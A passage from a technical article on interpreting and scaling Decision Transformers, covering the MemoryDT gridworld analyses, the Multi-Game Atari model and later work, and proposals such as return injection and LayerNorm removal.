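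The copies are not interchangeable inside the network, however. Bloom examined one head in the first layer and found that with a target of 0.90, the observation and action tokens attended mainly to the first observation, where the instruction is visible. With a target of 0, the later return and action tokens attended to the return token in the seventh position. He had some theories about this but published no explanation in either post. He considered moving to other kinds of trajectory model, and told a commenter that for harder BabyAI tasks he would be inclined to drop the return and use behaviour cloning.

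#### Success and failure, but not speed

The calibration curve for MemoryDT resembled that of the obstacle model. MemoryDT distinguished requests for success from requests for failure, but it had not learned how the return depends on the time taken. Under a 50-step limit, an agent that finishes in 10 steps earns 0.82, one that takes 20 earns 0.64, and one that takes 30 earns 0.46. A model that had learned this relationship would take longer when asked for 0.46 than when asked for 0.82.

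A shortage of slow successes is the likely cause in the obstacle room but a less convincing explanation here. In the temperature example, the noisy agent makes progress on about a third of its steps, so a six-step route takes it about 18 steps and earns about 0.68. But the delay comes from random useless actions, which give the model no consistent slow behaviour to imitate. The best it could do for a middling target is to assign more probability to useless actions. Rollouts that always execute the most probable action would not show even that change, because the correct action can remain the most probable one at every step. Calibration runs on data like these should therefore sample actions from the model's probabilities.

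The competent version of the agent rarely fails, so nearly all recorded returns of 0 must come from the noisy version. By Bayes' rule, a target of 0 should therefore favour noisy behaviour in general, as well as the wrong turn, which guarantees a return of 0. Bloom observed both effects. The model's most probable actions led to the wrong object, but its probabilities were more spread out, and it gave some weight to actions such as "drop" and "done", which it never did at a target of 0.90.

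### A fixed routine with one exception

Because the environment has only four variations, Bloom learned more by steering the agent himself than by watching it. His app lets a person choose the actions with the keyboard while it displays the model's preferences. Left alone, the model walked to the end of the corridor, turned towards one of the objects and went forward, so the turn was the only real decision. If Bloom turned the agent the other way, the model usually continued forward, even though it had preferred the opposite turn one step earlier.

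The exception occurs with a target of about 0.9 when the instruction is a key and the key is on the left. The agent should turn left, but the model's prediction is uncertain. If the agent follows the most probable actions, it turns right twice, which brings the instruction back into view, then turns right a third time and walks to the key. Three right turns leave the agent facing the same way as one left turn, so this "look back" takes two extra steps and lowers the return from 0.892 to 0.856.

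With a target of 0 in the same situation, the model turned right towards the ball with a probability of 88%. Bloom took this as a sign that it could tell which turn loses. A model that had lost track of the instruction would probably look back, but looking back also begins with a right turn, so the turn alone is ambiguous evidence. The October analysis is stronger because, with a target of 0, changing the instruction reversed the model's preference in this arrangement too.

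The BabyAI agent may have had this habit itself. The detour lowers return by only 0.036, so PPO had a weak training signal for removing it, and a model trained to imitate the agent would reproduce it. Bloom planned to compare the two agents' action preferences directly, which would test this.

### A direction for the instruction

Bloom and Bailey looked for the concept "the instruction is a key" in the embedding vectors. Bailey writes in *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* that Bloom did almost all of the analysis, while Bailey himself did engineering work and produced or improved many of the figures.

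They began by measuring the cosine similarity of the vectors, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Vectors for a key and a ball in the same square often pointed in nearly opposite directions, perhaps because a square can never hold both. The vectors for keys at (2,6), (0,5) and (4,2) formed a cluster. The instruction can appear in each of these seemingly unrelated squares of the agent's view: from the start, after an early turn, and when the agent looks back from the junction.

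The next step was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a group of vectors varies most. For the vectors of possible instructions, the first direction accounted for about 60% of the variance and separated keys from balls wherever they appeared. The network seems to have learned that a key means the same thing in any of these places, although nothing in its input format links the different appearances.

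For the targets, the same method gave two separate directions, one for the arrangement seen from the start and one for the view from the end of the corridor. Bloom and Bailey saw only a faint hint of a shared target direction and suspected that longer training might have produced one.

#### Testing the direction with decoys

A direction that separates keys from balls could still be irrelevant to the model's decisions, so Bloom and Bailey tested its effect by adding decoy objects to the first observation. If the real instruction is a key that contributes +1 along the direction, decoy balls at (0,5) and (4,2) should contribute about −1 each. The total would be about −1, as if the instruction were a ball. No such observation occurs in the training data.

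They measured the model's score for "left" minus its score for "right" at the junction, and compared it with the effect of actually swapping the instruction:

$$\text{restored effect} = \frac{d_{\text{decoys}} - d_{\text{original}}}{d_{\text{swapped}} - d_{\text{original}}}$$

For example, if the difference $d$ is 4 for the original, −4 after a real swap and −2.8 with decoys, the decoys restore 6.8/8 = 0.85 of the effect. Bloom and Bailey tested eight cases, covering both instructions, both target arrangements, and target returns of 0.892 and 0. Two decoys restored between 0.80 and 0.90 of the effect in most cases, and 0.92 in the best case.

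This is a good result for a prediction made from the weights, but one decoy should restore about half of the effect, and it did so in only about half of the cases. In others it did almost nothing. The decoy's position also mattered more than it should have. In one case, a key at (0,5) achieved 0.43 of the effect of both decoys, while a key at (4,2) achieved 0.03. The measure also doesn't show whether the turn changed. If a real swap moved the difference only from 4 to −0.5, restoring 0.85 of that change would leave the model still preferring left.

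Bloom and Bailey found that two decoys moved the embedding less far along the instruction direction than a real swap did, which explains part of the shortfall. When they changed the embedding along that direction alone, without adding any objects, the scores responded in much the same way. They concluded that the direction entirely explains the effect of the decoys. The similar responses support that, but a sharper test would add the decoys and remove only their component along the direction. If the conclusion is right, the decoys should then have no effect on the scores.

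The decoys also worked on a second model, MemoryDT-GatedMLP, which has a different type of MLP. Their effect here was closer to that of a real swap and sometimes exceeded it, though it was similarly inconsistent from one decoy to another. The direction is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But both models learned from the same 24,000 episodes, so other data for this task might not have led to the same feature.

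### Where the model departs from exclusive or

At a high target, MemoryDT mostly follows the XOR rule, and at a target of 0 it mostly does the opposite. In one exception, with the key on the left, the ball on the right and a target of 0.892, reversing the instruction along the instruction direction does not reverse the preferred turn.

Bloom and Bailey left the reason for later work, but the look back is probably the cause, since it occurs in the same arrangement at the same target. If the instruction is a ball, the agent should turn right. If it is a key, the model's preference is split between turning left and starting its look back, which also begins with a right turn. Changing the instruction therefore weakens the preference for "right" without producing a clear preference for "left".

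Numbers from the first post fit this account. With a key as the instruction, the score for "left" minus the score for "right" was −0.066, almost a tie. With a ball, it was −8.275, strongly in favour of "right". The post gives the target in these runs as 0, but it also reports an 88% probability of turning right for that target, which is inconsistent with a near tie. The labels of the high and low targets were probably swapped.

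#### The missing circuits

These findings are about the model's input vectors and their effect on its output. They don't show how the three layers combine the instruction with the targets, which is the step that has to compute the XOR.

Bloom first used activation patching, in which an analyst copies an internal activation from one run into another and measures how much of the difference in output this restores. When he changed the instruction, the information moved directly from the first observation to the current one, where the model predicts its next action. When he changed the target return, the results were harder to understand. Patching the MLP in the middle layer restored 87% of the effect, but patching the one in the last layer restored none. He called this weird and said he might have made a mistake.

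In a later update to his funders on the funding platform Manifund, Bloom reported several negative results from attempts to find circuits in these models. One reason he gave was that the processing is spread across many components. He said progress was slower than he had expected. With his funders' agreement, he moved to language models and sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

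## One large model trained on many Atari games

The two gridworld models each learned one small task. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained a single network with up to 200 million parameters to play 41 Atari games. They wanted to know whether reinforcement learning would benefit from larger models and more varied data, as language modelling had.

"Multi-Game Decision Transformers" started from 46 games in which DQN, an online agent, clearly beats random play. It held out five (Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and Star Gunner) to test transfer. For each of the other 41, it used data from two DQN training runs, with 50 saved versions of the agent per run and a million steps per version. That makes 4.1 billion steps in total and 100 million per game, 200 times as many per game as Chen and colleagues took from DQN recordings in their 2021 experiments.

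The recordings range from beginner to expert play, and Lee and colleagues did not filter or balance them. They argued that poor play is more varied than good play and that a network can learn from it what bad decisions lead to. They also saw no obvious cutoff between expert and non-expert episodes.

| Parameters | Layers | Width | Heads per layer | Training time on 64 TPUv4 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
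| 10 million | 4 | 512 | 8 | 1 day |
| 40 million | 6 | 768 | 12 | 2 days |
| 200 million | 10 | 1,280 | 20 | 8 days |

The largest model took too much compute to train more than once, so Lee and colleagues tuned the settings on the 40-million-parameter model and reused them for the largest one.

### From screen to tokens

Each timestep becomes 39 tokens, in this order:

$$o_1, \dots, o_{36}, \; \hat{R}, \; a, \; r$$

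Each time step is represented by 39 tokens. The first 36 come from the screen, an 84 × 84 greyscale image that the program cuts into a 6 × 6 grid of 14 × 14 pixel patches. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector. The other three tokens are the return-to-go, the action (one of 18 joystick moves) and the reward. The full dataset contains about 160 billion tokens.

The context covers only four timesteps, or 156 tokens. Each timestep has a single frame, so the model gets about as much screen history as Chen and colleagues' model did with a context length of 1, the setting where that model's scores collapsed. But the multi-game model also gets its last three actions and rewards, and it was trained on far more data, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

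Rewards are −1, 0 or +1, regardless of how many points the game awards. The return therefore counts scoring events, so hitting a target worth 200 points adds as much as hitting one worth 10. This puts games with very different scoring systems on a similar scale. Returns are whole numbers from −20 to 100, each with its own token. That range covers most returns in the data, but in Enduro, a racing game, recorded returns go above 1,000. The return token there presumably stays at its maximum for most of a good episode and can't distinguish good play from excellent play.

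The loss is the cross-entropy on the return, action and reward tokens; the model doesn't predict images. The return comes after the observation, so the model can predict it from the screen image. In the 2021 design the return came first, because the user supplied it.

### A target the model chooses for itself

Setting a target by hand for each of 41 games would be tedious, but if the model simply sampled from its own return predictions, it would imitate the average recording, including the beginners. Lee and colleagues therefore shifted the predictions towards high returns before sampling:

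$$P(R \mid \text{expert}, h) \propto P_\theta(R \mid h)\,\exp\left(\kappa\,\frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}\right)$$

Here $h$ is everything in the context up to the current screen, $P_\theta$ is the model's prediction, $R_{\text{low}}$ is −20 and $R_{\text{high}}$ is 100. The formula applies Bayes' rule and assumes that the chance of an episode being expert play grows exponentially with its return. The strength $\kappa$ sets how fast this chance grows, and the paper uses 10.

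Suppose the model considers three returns possible:

| Return | Model's prediction | Factor at $\kappa = 10$ | Prediction × factor | Chance of becoming the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | $e^{2.5}$ = 12.2 | 8.5 | 12% |
| 40 | 29% | $e^{5}$ = 148 | 43.0 | 62% |
| 70 | 1% | $e^{7.5}$ = 1,808 | 18.1 | 26% |

The last column divides each product by the sum of the products, 69.7, to give a probability. The program samples a return using these probabilities, then samples an action conditioned on that return. It repeats this with a new prediction at each step, so it never subtracts rewards from an initial target.

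The strength controls how far the target moves away from typical play:

| Strength $\kappa$ | Target 10 | Target 40 | Target 70 | Average target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 29% | 1% | 19 |
| 5 | 38% | 55% | 7% | 31 |
| 10 | 12% | 62% | 26% | 44 |
| 20 | 0.3% | 16% | 83% | 65 |

At 0, the target return is the one the model predicts. At 20, the target is nearly always a return to which the model assigns a 1% probability, which is close to the old practice of using the maximum return as the target.

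The tilt multiplies the model's own prediction, so a return with a predicted probability of zero can never become the target. If the model gave a return of 100 a probability of one in a million, a tilt of strength 10 would select it about once in 3,000 draws. The predicted returns should also drop when the agent loses a life, which lowers the next target. A target updated only by subtracting the rewards received would stay too high, as in the corridor example.

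This doesn't solve the problem of luck, because the prediction reflects how often a return occurred, not whether the action caused it. In the earlier gamble, if the range were set to that game's returns of −1 to 5, a strength of 10 would make the target return 5 about 99% of the time, leading the model to choose the worse action. Luck had less chance to affect the Atari tests because Lee and colleagues switched off sticky actions, which make the emulator randomly repeat the previous move.

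The same tilt strength also has very different effects in different games. Recorded returns in Gravitar run from 0 to about 6, so the tilt favours the best return over the worst by a factor of only 1.6. In Breakout, returns run to about 100, and the factor is over 4,000.

### Scores on the 41 training games

The 200-million-parameter model scored 126% of human performance, with random play again counted as 0, while the recordings scored 101%. Both figures are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the games by score, so a few unusually high or low scores don't distort them.

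The raw scores show how much the games vary. The behaviour cloning baseline is the same transformer without return tokens. The online baseline is a multi-game version of DQN with a convolutional network, and the CQL baseline trains the same type of network on the recorded data.

| Game | Multi-Game DT | BC | Online DQN | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 14,706 | 5,163 | 2,949 | 950 |
| Breakout | 291 | 186 | 33 | 62 |
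| Qbert | 13,734 | 11,277 | 4,227 | 11,700 |
| Seaquest | 5,174 | 1,176 | 1,415 | 643 |
| Bank Heist | 5 | 63 | 1,070 | 20 |
| Video Pinball | 1,008 | 1,141 | 85,351 | 0 |

Overall, the Decision Transformer came first among the multi-game models and online DQN second, but agents trained on a single game did better than any of them. Lee and colleagues say the Decision Transformer beat behaviour cloning in 31 of the 41 games, though it is ahead in 35 in their table of raw scores. Either count favours return conditioning more clearly than the single-game tests of 2021 did. Some of the gain could come from the extra training signal of predicting returns, which only the Decision Transformer learned to do.

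The model's three best episodes also beat the best recorded score in several games. That is a stronger result than beating the average recorded score, which a model can do just by not copying the beginners' mistakes.

#### Poor recordings helped

To test whether the non-expert play was useful, Lee and colleagues retrained their 40-million-parameter models on only the top 10% of episodes in each game. Behaviour cloning improved, as it had on the robot tasks, but the Decision Transformer got worse. The Decision Transformer trained on all the episodes also outperformed behaviour cloning trained on only the top 10%.

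This is better evidence that poor trajectories are useful than the robot benchmarks provided. A tenth of this dataset is still hundreds of millions of steps, so a shortage of data is less likely to explain the result. However, this test also lacked an equally large set of good episodes for comparison.

#### New games

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the trained model on each of the five held-out games, using 1% of the game's recordings and 100,000 updates. The model beat CQL and three methods that pre-train a network to represent the screen, and larger Decision Transformers did better than smaller ones. The comparison included a CQL model trained from scratch but no such Decision Transformer, so it supports the method as a whole but doesn't show how much training on the other 41 games contributed.

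### Did only the Decision Transformer improve with size?

The multi-game Decision Transformer's score rose at each step from 10 to 200 million parameters. Lee and colleagues trained the 40-million model five times and reported an average score of 95%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The large model's 126% is six standard deviations above that, so random seeds are unlikely to explain the gap, even though the large model was trained only once. CQL did not improve with size, and its larger versions did much worse after fine-tuning on new games. Lee and colleagues blamed the instability of learning from bootstrapped estimates.

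Later in 2022, *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* disputed this. It replaced CQL's convolutional network, Impala, with a ResNet, a deeper type of image network. It also had the model predict a distribution over returns instead of one number, and scaled its internal feature vectors to a fixed length. With these changes, CQL kept improving as the model grew. The paper points out that a return-conditioned Impala network had also got worse as it grew, so the decline probably came more from the network than from value-based learning.

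| Training data, 40 games | Score of the data | DT, 200 million parameters | Improved CQL, 80 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of DQN's training | 93.5% | 111.8% | 114.1% |
| First 20% of DQN's training | 51% | 30.6% | 77.8% |

With expert play in the data, the two methods are too close to separate, since each result comes from one seed. Without it, the Decision Transformer scored below the play it was trained on, while CQL could combine useful parts of mediocre episodes. So the 126% score depended on having plenty of good play to select from. *Scaling Offline Model-Based RL via Jointly-Optimized World-Action Model Pretraining* (2024) used a different value-based design, training one model on 15 Atari games to predict what happens next as well as to act. Its performance also rose with model size.

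### Better targets for the same weights

*Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (Tatematsu and Wachi, 2025) retested the released 200-million-parameter model. In two games, the tilt could select targets between 60 and 100, although no recorded episode had returned that much. The model's return predictions also differed markedly from the data. Because the tilt multiplies these predictions, it can keep targets realistic only if the predictions are realistic.

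The first change replaces the exponential assumption with weights calculated by counting each game's recorded episodes. If 200 episodes had a return of 40, and 150 of those came from the last tenth of DQN's training, a return of 40 gets a weight of 150/200 = 0.75. A second change mixes the recorded distribution of returns into the prediction when the two disagree. Neither change requires retraining the model.

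| Method for choosing the target | Score over 39 games (human = 1) |
|---|---|
| Original tilt | 1.35 |
| Corrected predictions only | 1.37 |
| Weights counted per game only | 1.61 |
| Both | 1.73 |

Nearly all the improvement came with the counted weights. The network could evidently play better than its 2022 score suggested, and a poor choice of target had lowered that score. Scores were more than 10% higher in 14 games and more than 10% lower in four. In Video Pinball, the model scores about −11 with either method, far below random play.

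### Does scaling continue with more tasks?

In *Mastering Massive Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Mixture-of-Expert Decision Transformer*, Kong, Ma and colleagues (2025) found much less benefit from model size on 160 simulated control tasks. They used Prompt-DT, a return-conditioned model that receives a short sample trajectory to identify the task.

| Model size | 10 tasks | 80 tasks | 160 tasks |
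|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million parameters | 82.4 | 65.1 | 61.5 |
| 173 million parameters | 88.2 | 75.7 | 71.7 |

Even the large model trained on 160 tasks scored well below the small one trained on 10. Increasing model size raised scores, but Kong and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement beyond about 20 million parameters. They attribute the drop in scores as tasks were added to gradient conflict, which occurs when an update that helps one task would hurt another. Consistent with this, the gradients of individual tasks agreed less with the average gradient as the number of tasks grew. However, most of that change happened before 40 tasks, while scores kept falling slowly beyond that point.

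They address this by giving small groups of tasks their own parameters. They first train a shared model on all the tasks, then train extra MLPs, called experts, each on one group of tasks, and finally train a router that weights the experts. Performance then kept rising as they added experts. Training all the parts together helped only slightly, so the separate stages matter.

The Atari model improved between 40 and 200 million parameters, sizes at which Prompt-DT had already levelled off. Atari models have to process images, which may take more capacity than processing joint positions, but neither paper includes a test of this.

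#### Dropping the return

Gato, which Reed and colleagues introduced in 2022, has no return input, so it doesn't require a choice of target return. *A Survey on Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes its training data as a very large mixture of text, images and recorded decisions. *On Transforming Reinforcement Learning by Transformer* (2022) explains that Gato turns all of these into one flat sequence of tokens and computes its loss only on text and recorded actions. Its control data are almost all near-optimal, and the user supplies an expert trajectory as a prompt at the start of a task. In effect, this is large-scale filtered behaviour cloning in which the prompt identifies the task. Gato covers about 600 tasks, but Kong and colleagues call its results on control tasks suboptimal.

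LDM-v0, a more recent model, also works without a target return. Kulak (2026) describes it in a company preprint, *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models*. It was trained on about 3,000 environments, including robots, driving, trading and video games, and predicts the next action from past observations, actions, rewards and episode endings. It packs each timestep into one token, so its context covers 2,048 steps, compared with four for the Atari model.

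To get good actions without discarding poor episodes, Kulak trained separate agents for each environment and recorded everything they did while learning. He then ran each finished agent on every recorded observation and used the actions it chose as training labels. The data therefore include situations caused by poor play, paired with competent actions. This is close to DAgger's remedy for compounding errors, except that the situations come from the agents' mistakes rather than the model's own. The method requires the finished agents, which aren't available for most existing datasets.

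The main model has 308 million parameters. It matched the specialised agents in about 1,000 environments and reached at least 80% of their performance in over 1,600, roughly half of the total. Performance rose clearly from 32 to 308 million parameters but appeared to level off at 736 million. The comparison with the largest model isn't clean, because memory limits forced it to use a smaller batch (384 instead of 1,024). Kulak tested mainly on environments from the training set, so the results provide little evidence about performance on new tasks.

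### Tracing computations in the Atari model

Lee and colleagues examined their model's internals only briefly. They show attention maps for selected heads, which focus on the player's character, the ball in Breakout or the remaining blocks. Like the attention patterns discussed earlier, these maps don't show what a head outputs, and Lee and colleagues did not disable any heads to see whether play changed.

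A fuller analysis would take far more work than for MemoryDT. The large model has 200 attention heads and a context of 156 tokens, while MemoryDT has 24 heads and 26 tokens. Patching every head at every position separately takes 31,200 runs instead of 624, and those cover only one moment in one game. The work would have to be repeated for each game, because a head that tracks the ball in Breakout may do something unrelated in Seaquest. With only one large training run, nobody can check whether the same circuit would form again.

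With image inputs, an analyst has to find out how the network represents an object such as a ball before studying how it responds to one. In the gridworld analyses, Bloom and Bailey could compare the learned vectors for "key at (2,6)" and "ball at (2,6)" because each was a separate input. An Atari patch is 196 brightness values, and no single value represents a ball. If the ball moves by one pixel, the patch's vector changes, and a ball that crosses the edge of a patch is split between two tokens. Patches of the same frame can also attend to each other in both directions, so information about the ball can spread to other tokens in the first layer.

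The effect of disabling a head is also harder to interpret here because the model samples its own target return. In the gridworld models the return came from outside, so disabling a head could not change it. Here a disabled head can affect the action directly, or it can lower the predicted return, which lowers the sampled target and so changes the action. Separating the two effects requires running each test both with the return token held fixed and with the model sampling it, over enough runs to average out the randomness.

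## Changes that would make larger models trainable and analysable

Bloom and Bailey did not find the full circuit of MemoryDT, which has a little over a million parameters. The largest Atari model has 200 million. Several changes to the data, inputs and architecture might make larger models easier to train and analyse, but much of the evidence comes from other kinds of model.

| Change | Status |
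|---|---|
| Source agents of chosen quality | Proposal; the traffic-light study varied the mixture but measured only performance |
| Varied goal positions and colours | Proposal |
| Return outside the token sequence | Tested on Decision Transformers for score, not for analysis |
| Behaviour cloning twin | Common as a score baseline; a proposal for analysis |
| LayerNorm removal after training | Tested on language models |
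| Sparse autoencoders | Tested on other policies |
| Saved checkpoints | Proposal; tested on a similar gridworld model |

### Source agents of known quality

The obstacle model got a return of about 0.8 when conditioned on 0.3, probably because its training recordings contained few slow successes. Joseph Bloom wrote that learning to simulate many agents is harder than learning to be one, so later models might need more or better-sampled data.

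A simple scheme is to save the source agent at several points during its training, measure each version's average return, and record the same number of episodes from each. But an agent that averages 0.4 may earn 0.8 in half its episodes and 0 in the rest, which leaves the dataset with no returns near 0.4. The researcher therefore has to check the returns of individual episodes and fill any gap with an agent that is reliably slow. The researcher can train such an agent with a reward that peaks at a later arrival time, then relabel its episodes with the original reward.

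Storing which agent produced each episode also helps. The model never receives this label, but an analyst can test whether the residual stream contains it. This would check the idea, raised for both Atari and MemoryDT, that the model uses its history to infer which agent it is imitating.

The cost is mostly effort, since someone has to train and measure several source agents.

### Environments without accidental regularities

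In the obstacle room, the goal was always green and in the corner. Bloom planned to move it around and change the colours of goals and obstacles, or to leave colour out of the input. This should produce features that are easier to interpret, according to the diversity hypothesis.

The goal's properties, such as its colour and position, have to vary independently. If the goal moves but is green whenever it is near a wall, the model can still use one property as a stand-in for the other. With 20 possible goal squares and six colours, there are 120 combinations. A researcher could train on 100 of them and test on the other 20, which would show whether the model recognises a goal in a combination of colour and position that was absent from training.

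*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used this kind of design for a language-model agent that navigates grids. It varied the grid size from 7 to 15, along with the start and goal positions, and tested whether a small decoder could recover the agent's plan from its activations.

Without such variation, larger policies can fail when a task changes slightly. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studies vision-language-action models, robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. These policies succeed over 90% of the time on the standard simulated tasks. But in an earlier benchmark that the paper cites, moving the objects slightly cut the success rate of two policies to 0% and of a third, π0.5, to at most 38%.

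To find out why, Grant and colleagues recorded the activations of π0.5 during one task and inserted them while the robot faced a different scene. The robot's movements matched the recorded task 99.6% of the time. In tests with a real arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres after recording. With the recorded activations inserted, the arm went to the object's original position in all 50 trials. They concluded that the policy replays movements tied to coordinates instead of reaching for an object.

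This evidence is weaker than it looks because the experiment overwrote layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer component, when the network had probably almost finished computing the movement. Replaying those activations would replay the movement whether earlier layers represented an object or a position. Without the insertion, the real arm went to the displaced object. The drop in success when objects move is better evidence that the policy relies on position. The most direct test would be to train the same policy on fixed and on varied layouts and then move the objects.

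Accidental regularities can also mislead a policy trained in a rich environment. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) analysed VPT, a published Minecraft agent. When a villager in brown clothes stood still under green leaves, the agent mistook him for a tree trunk and punched him to death.

Varied environments are harder to learn, so they require more recordings and better source agents. They may also require a larger model, which would conflict with the aim of keeping the model small.

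### From MiniGrid to Atari

Bloom proposed a progression of tasks from MiniGrid to Procgen, then Atari, then the tasks Gato was trained on. Procgen is a set of simple video games that generate new levels automatically, so it already provides varied layouts.

Moving from MiniGrid to Procgen is a big step because the input changes from labelled objects to pixels. Alex Turner, whose team was then analysing a maze-solving agent from Procgen, told Bloom about the difficulty. Their network had 16 convolutional layers and no residual stream to split into the contributions of attention heads. A Decision Transformer would still have that stream, but its image encoder would be difficult to analyse in the same way.

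BabyAI fits well between the two. It keeps MiniGrid's labelled objects and adds written instructions from a small vocabulary, which could be placed before the trajectory in the model's input. An analyst can change one word, such as the colour of the object to fetch, and trace the effect. The tasks also take more steps, so the model must retain more information. Because the instruction already specifies the goal, the return is less necessary, which is one reason to consider behaviour cloning there.

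### Injecting the return outside the sequence

The standard design gives the return its own token at every timestep. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, argue that a single number shouldn't get as much computation as a full observation. Their model, SlimDT, combines the return with the observation, so the transformer's input sequence contains only observation and action tokens.

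With a context of $k$ timesteps, the sequence shrinks from $3k$ tokens to $2k$. Attention compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons falls by 56%, from $9k^2$ to $4k^2$. For the usual 20 timesteps, the sequence goes from 60 tokens to 40, and the number of comparisons from 3,600 to 1,600.

The total reduction is smaller, because the rest of a transformer layer processes each token separately and its computation falls only by a third. In a model as narrow as SlimDT (128 numbers per token), that part accounts for most of the computation. If the MLP is four times as wide as the stream, as is usual, a layer needs about 12.7 million multiplications for 60 tokens and 8.3 million for 40, a reduction of 35%. In the multi-game Atari model, which has 39 tokens per timestep, removing the return would hardly reduce the computation.

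Wang and colleagues tried three ways of combining the return with the observation:

- Concatenation: a linear map expands the return into a longer vector, which the program appends to the observation. Another linear map turns the result into a token.
- Adaptive layer normalisation: the program normalises the observation's vector, then scales and shifts it by amounts computed from the return.
- Cross-attention: each timestep receives a mixture of the observations in the window, and the returns help determine the weights. This costs another $k^2$ comparisons.

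The target return can enter before or after the transformer. If it enters after, the transformer processes the observations and actions without information about the target, and the return only modifies the transformer's output.

#### Scores and ablations

SlimDT averaged 82.6 over five seeds on nine D4RL locomotion datasets, compared with 76.2 for the Decision Transformer. More than half of the gain came from Hopper's medium dataset, where the score rose from 67.6 to 99.4. SlimDT scored slightly lower than the Decision Transformer on Walker's medium-replay dataset (77.6 against 79.4).

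The baseline may not be entirely fair. Wang and colleagues say they built both models with the same library, but the Decision Transformer's averages on the medium and medium-expert datasets (61.4 and 100.8) are identical to those from 2021. If they copied those scores, differences in code could explain part of the gain.

The ablations use six datasets from Adroit, the simulated robot hand:

| How the return enters | Average score |
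|---|---|
| Own token in the sequence (DT) | 32.2 |
| Concatenation, return expanded to 32 numbers | 43.8 |
| Concatenation, 64 numbers | 45.6 |
| Concatenation, 128 numbers | 42.0 |
| Cross-attention with keys from the returns, before the transformer | 48.3 |
| The same, after the transformer | 38.8 |
| The same, before the transformer, with a causal mask | 39.5 |
| Cross-attention with queries from the returns, before the transformer | 43.3 |

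The headline score of 53.1 on these tasks comes from choosing the best of eight cross-attention variants separately for each dataset. The best single variant scored 48.3. All eleven variants with published scores beat the Decision Transformer's average, which is some support for the basic idea, but Wang and colleagues also tried several variants that failed and gave no scores for them.

Adaptive normalisation gave the best locomotion results when the return entered after the transformer, but it failed on Adroit. Wang and colleagues suggest that Adroit's rewards jump when something important happens, so the model benefits from seeing the returns of several timesteps together. Two forms of cross-attention did not converge, including the standard form, which takes both keys and values from the returns. Appending the return to the observation also failed when the return was not expanded first.

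The missing causal mask in the best variant is a concern. Without it, the vector for an early timestep can include later observations, which reveal the action the model has to predict at that timestep. In a rollout, the newest timestep has no later observations, so the training loss would be even less informative than usual about how well the model acts.

#### What injection changes for an analyst

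Wang and colleagues did not study whether SlimDT is easier to interpret. Injecting the return removes the repeated return tokens that complicated the analysis of MemoryDT, but it also mixes the return into the observation's vector before the transformer. In the standard design, only attention can bring the return to the observation, so Bloom could start by examining attention.

Concatenation is probably the easiest variant to analyse. Two linear maps in a row amount to one, so the token is

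$$x = W o + R\,v + b$$

where $o$ is the observation, $R$ is the return, and $W$, $v$ and $b$ are learned. The return adds a multiple of one fixed direction, and an analyst can remove or change that part exactly. The same algebra suggests that expanding the return to 32, 64 or 128 numbers affects only how training proceeds, since all three can represent the same functions. Adaptive normalisation would instead add a LayerNorm at the point the analyst most wants to understand.

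The evaluation also used a single high target return per task, such as 7,200 on Hopper, so there is no calibration curve to show whether injection makes the model follow its target better or worse.

*DT-JEPA* (Ni, Ni and colleagues, 2026) goes further and replaces the return with a predicted vector that summarises the next stretch of the trajectory. The model samples from this prediction and uses the sample to scale and shift the transformer's output before choosing an action. It can therefore train on recordings without rewards. The vector also carries more information than a return, since very different futures can earn the same total. But it seems worse for control and analysis, because a person can set a return of 0.5 but not a vector whose entries have no known meaning.

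### A behaviour cloning twin

A less demanding change is to train a behaviour cloning model alongside the Decision Transformer, with the same recordings, architecture and random seed but without return conditioning. Researchers already compare scores against such models. Comparing the internals too could separate what the network uses for the task from what it uses to follow a target return. For example, if both models have an attention head that detects walls, wall detection doesn't depend on return conditioning.

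The two models may also differ by chance, so the comparison needs several pairs. For small models the extra training costs little.

The twin shouldn't replace the Decision Transformer altogether, because changing the target return is useful for analysis. Bloom compared this to flashing a light on and off from a distance. If an analyst switches the target return from 0.9 to 0 and keeps the observation the same, whatever changes inside the network may be part of the circuit that handles the target return.

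### Removing LayerNorm after training

LayerNorm helps a deep transformer train, but it makes the contribution of each component depend on all the others. Suppose one head adds 2 to the score for "forward" before normalisation. If the final vector has a standard deviation of 4, the head contributes 0.5 afterwards. If another head's output raises the standard deviation to 5, the first head contributes 0.4, although its output hasn't changed.

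Bloom successfully trained his one-layer model without LayerNorm. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, expect training without it to work only for small language models. They instead train with LayerNorm and remove it afterwards, as Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, had done for the smallest GPT-2 model.

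The method replaces the standard deviation $\sigma$, which differs for every vector, with a fixed average $\bar\sigma$:

$$\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the vector's entries, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned scale and shift. The new version is linear apart from the constant shift. Replacing every LayerNorm at once breaks the model, so Baroni and colleagues replace one at a time and fine-tune for a few steps after each. They start with the LayerNorms before the MLPs, then replace those before the attention heads, and then the final LayerNorm. An extra loss term keeps the standard deviations similar across positions, so that one fixed value fits all of them.

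They did this for four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives the cross-entropy on held-out text, with a control that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm.

| Model | Fine-tuning steps | With LayerNorm | Without LayerNorm | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 300 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| Medium | 500 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
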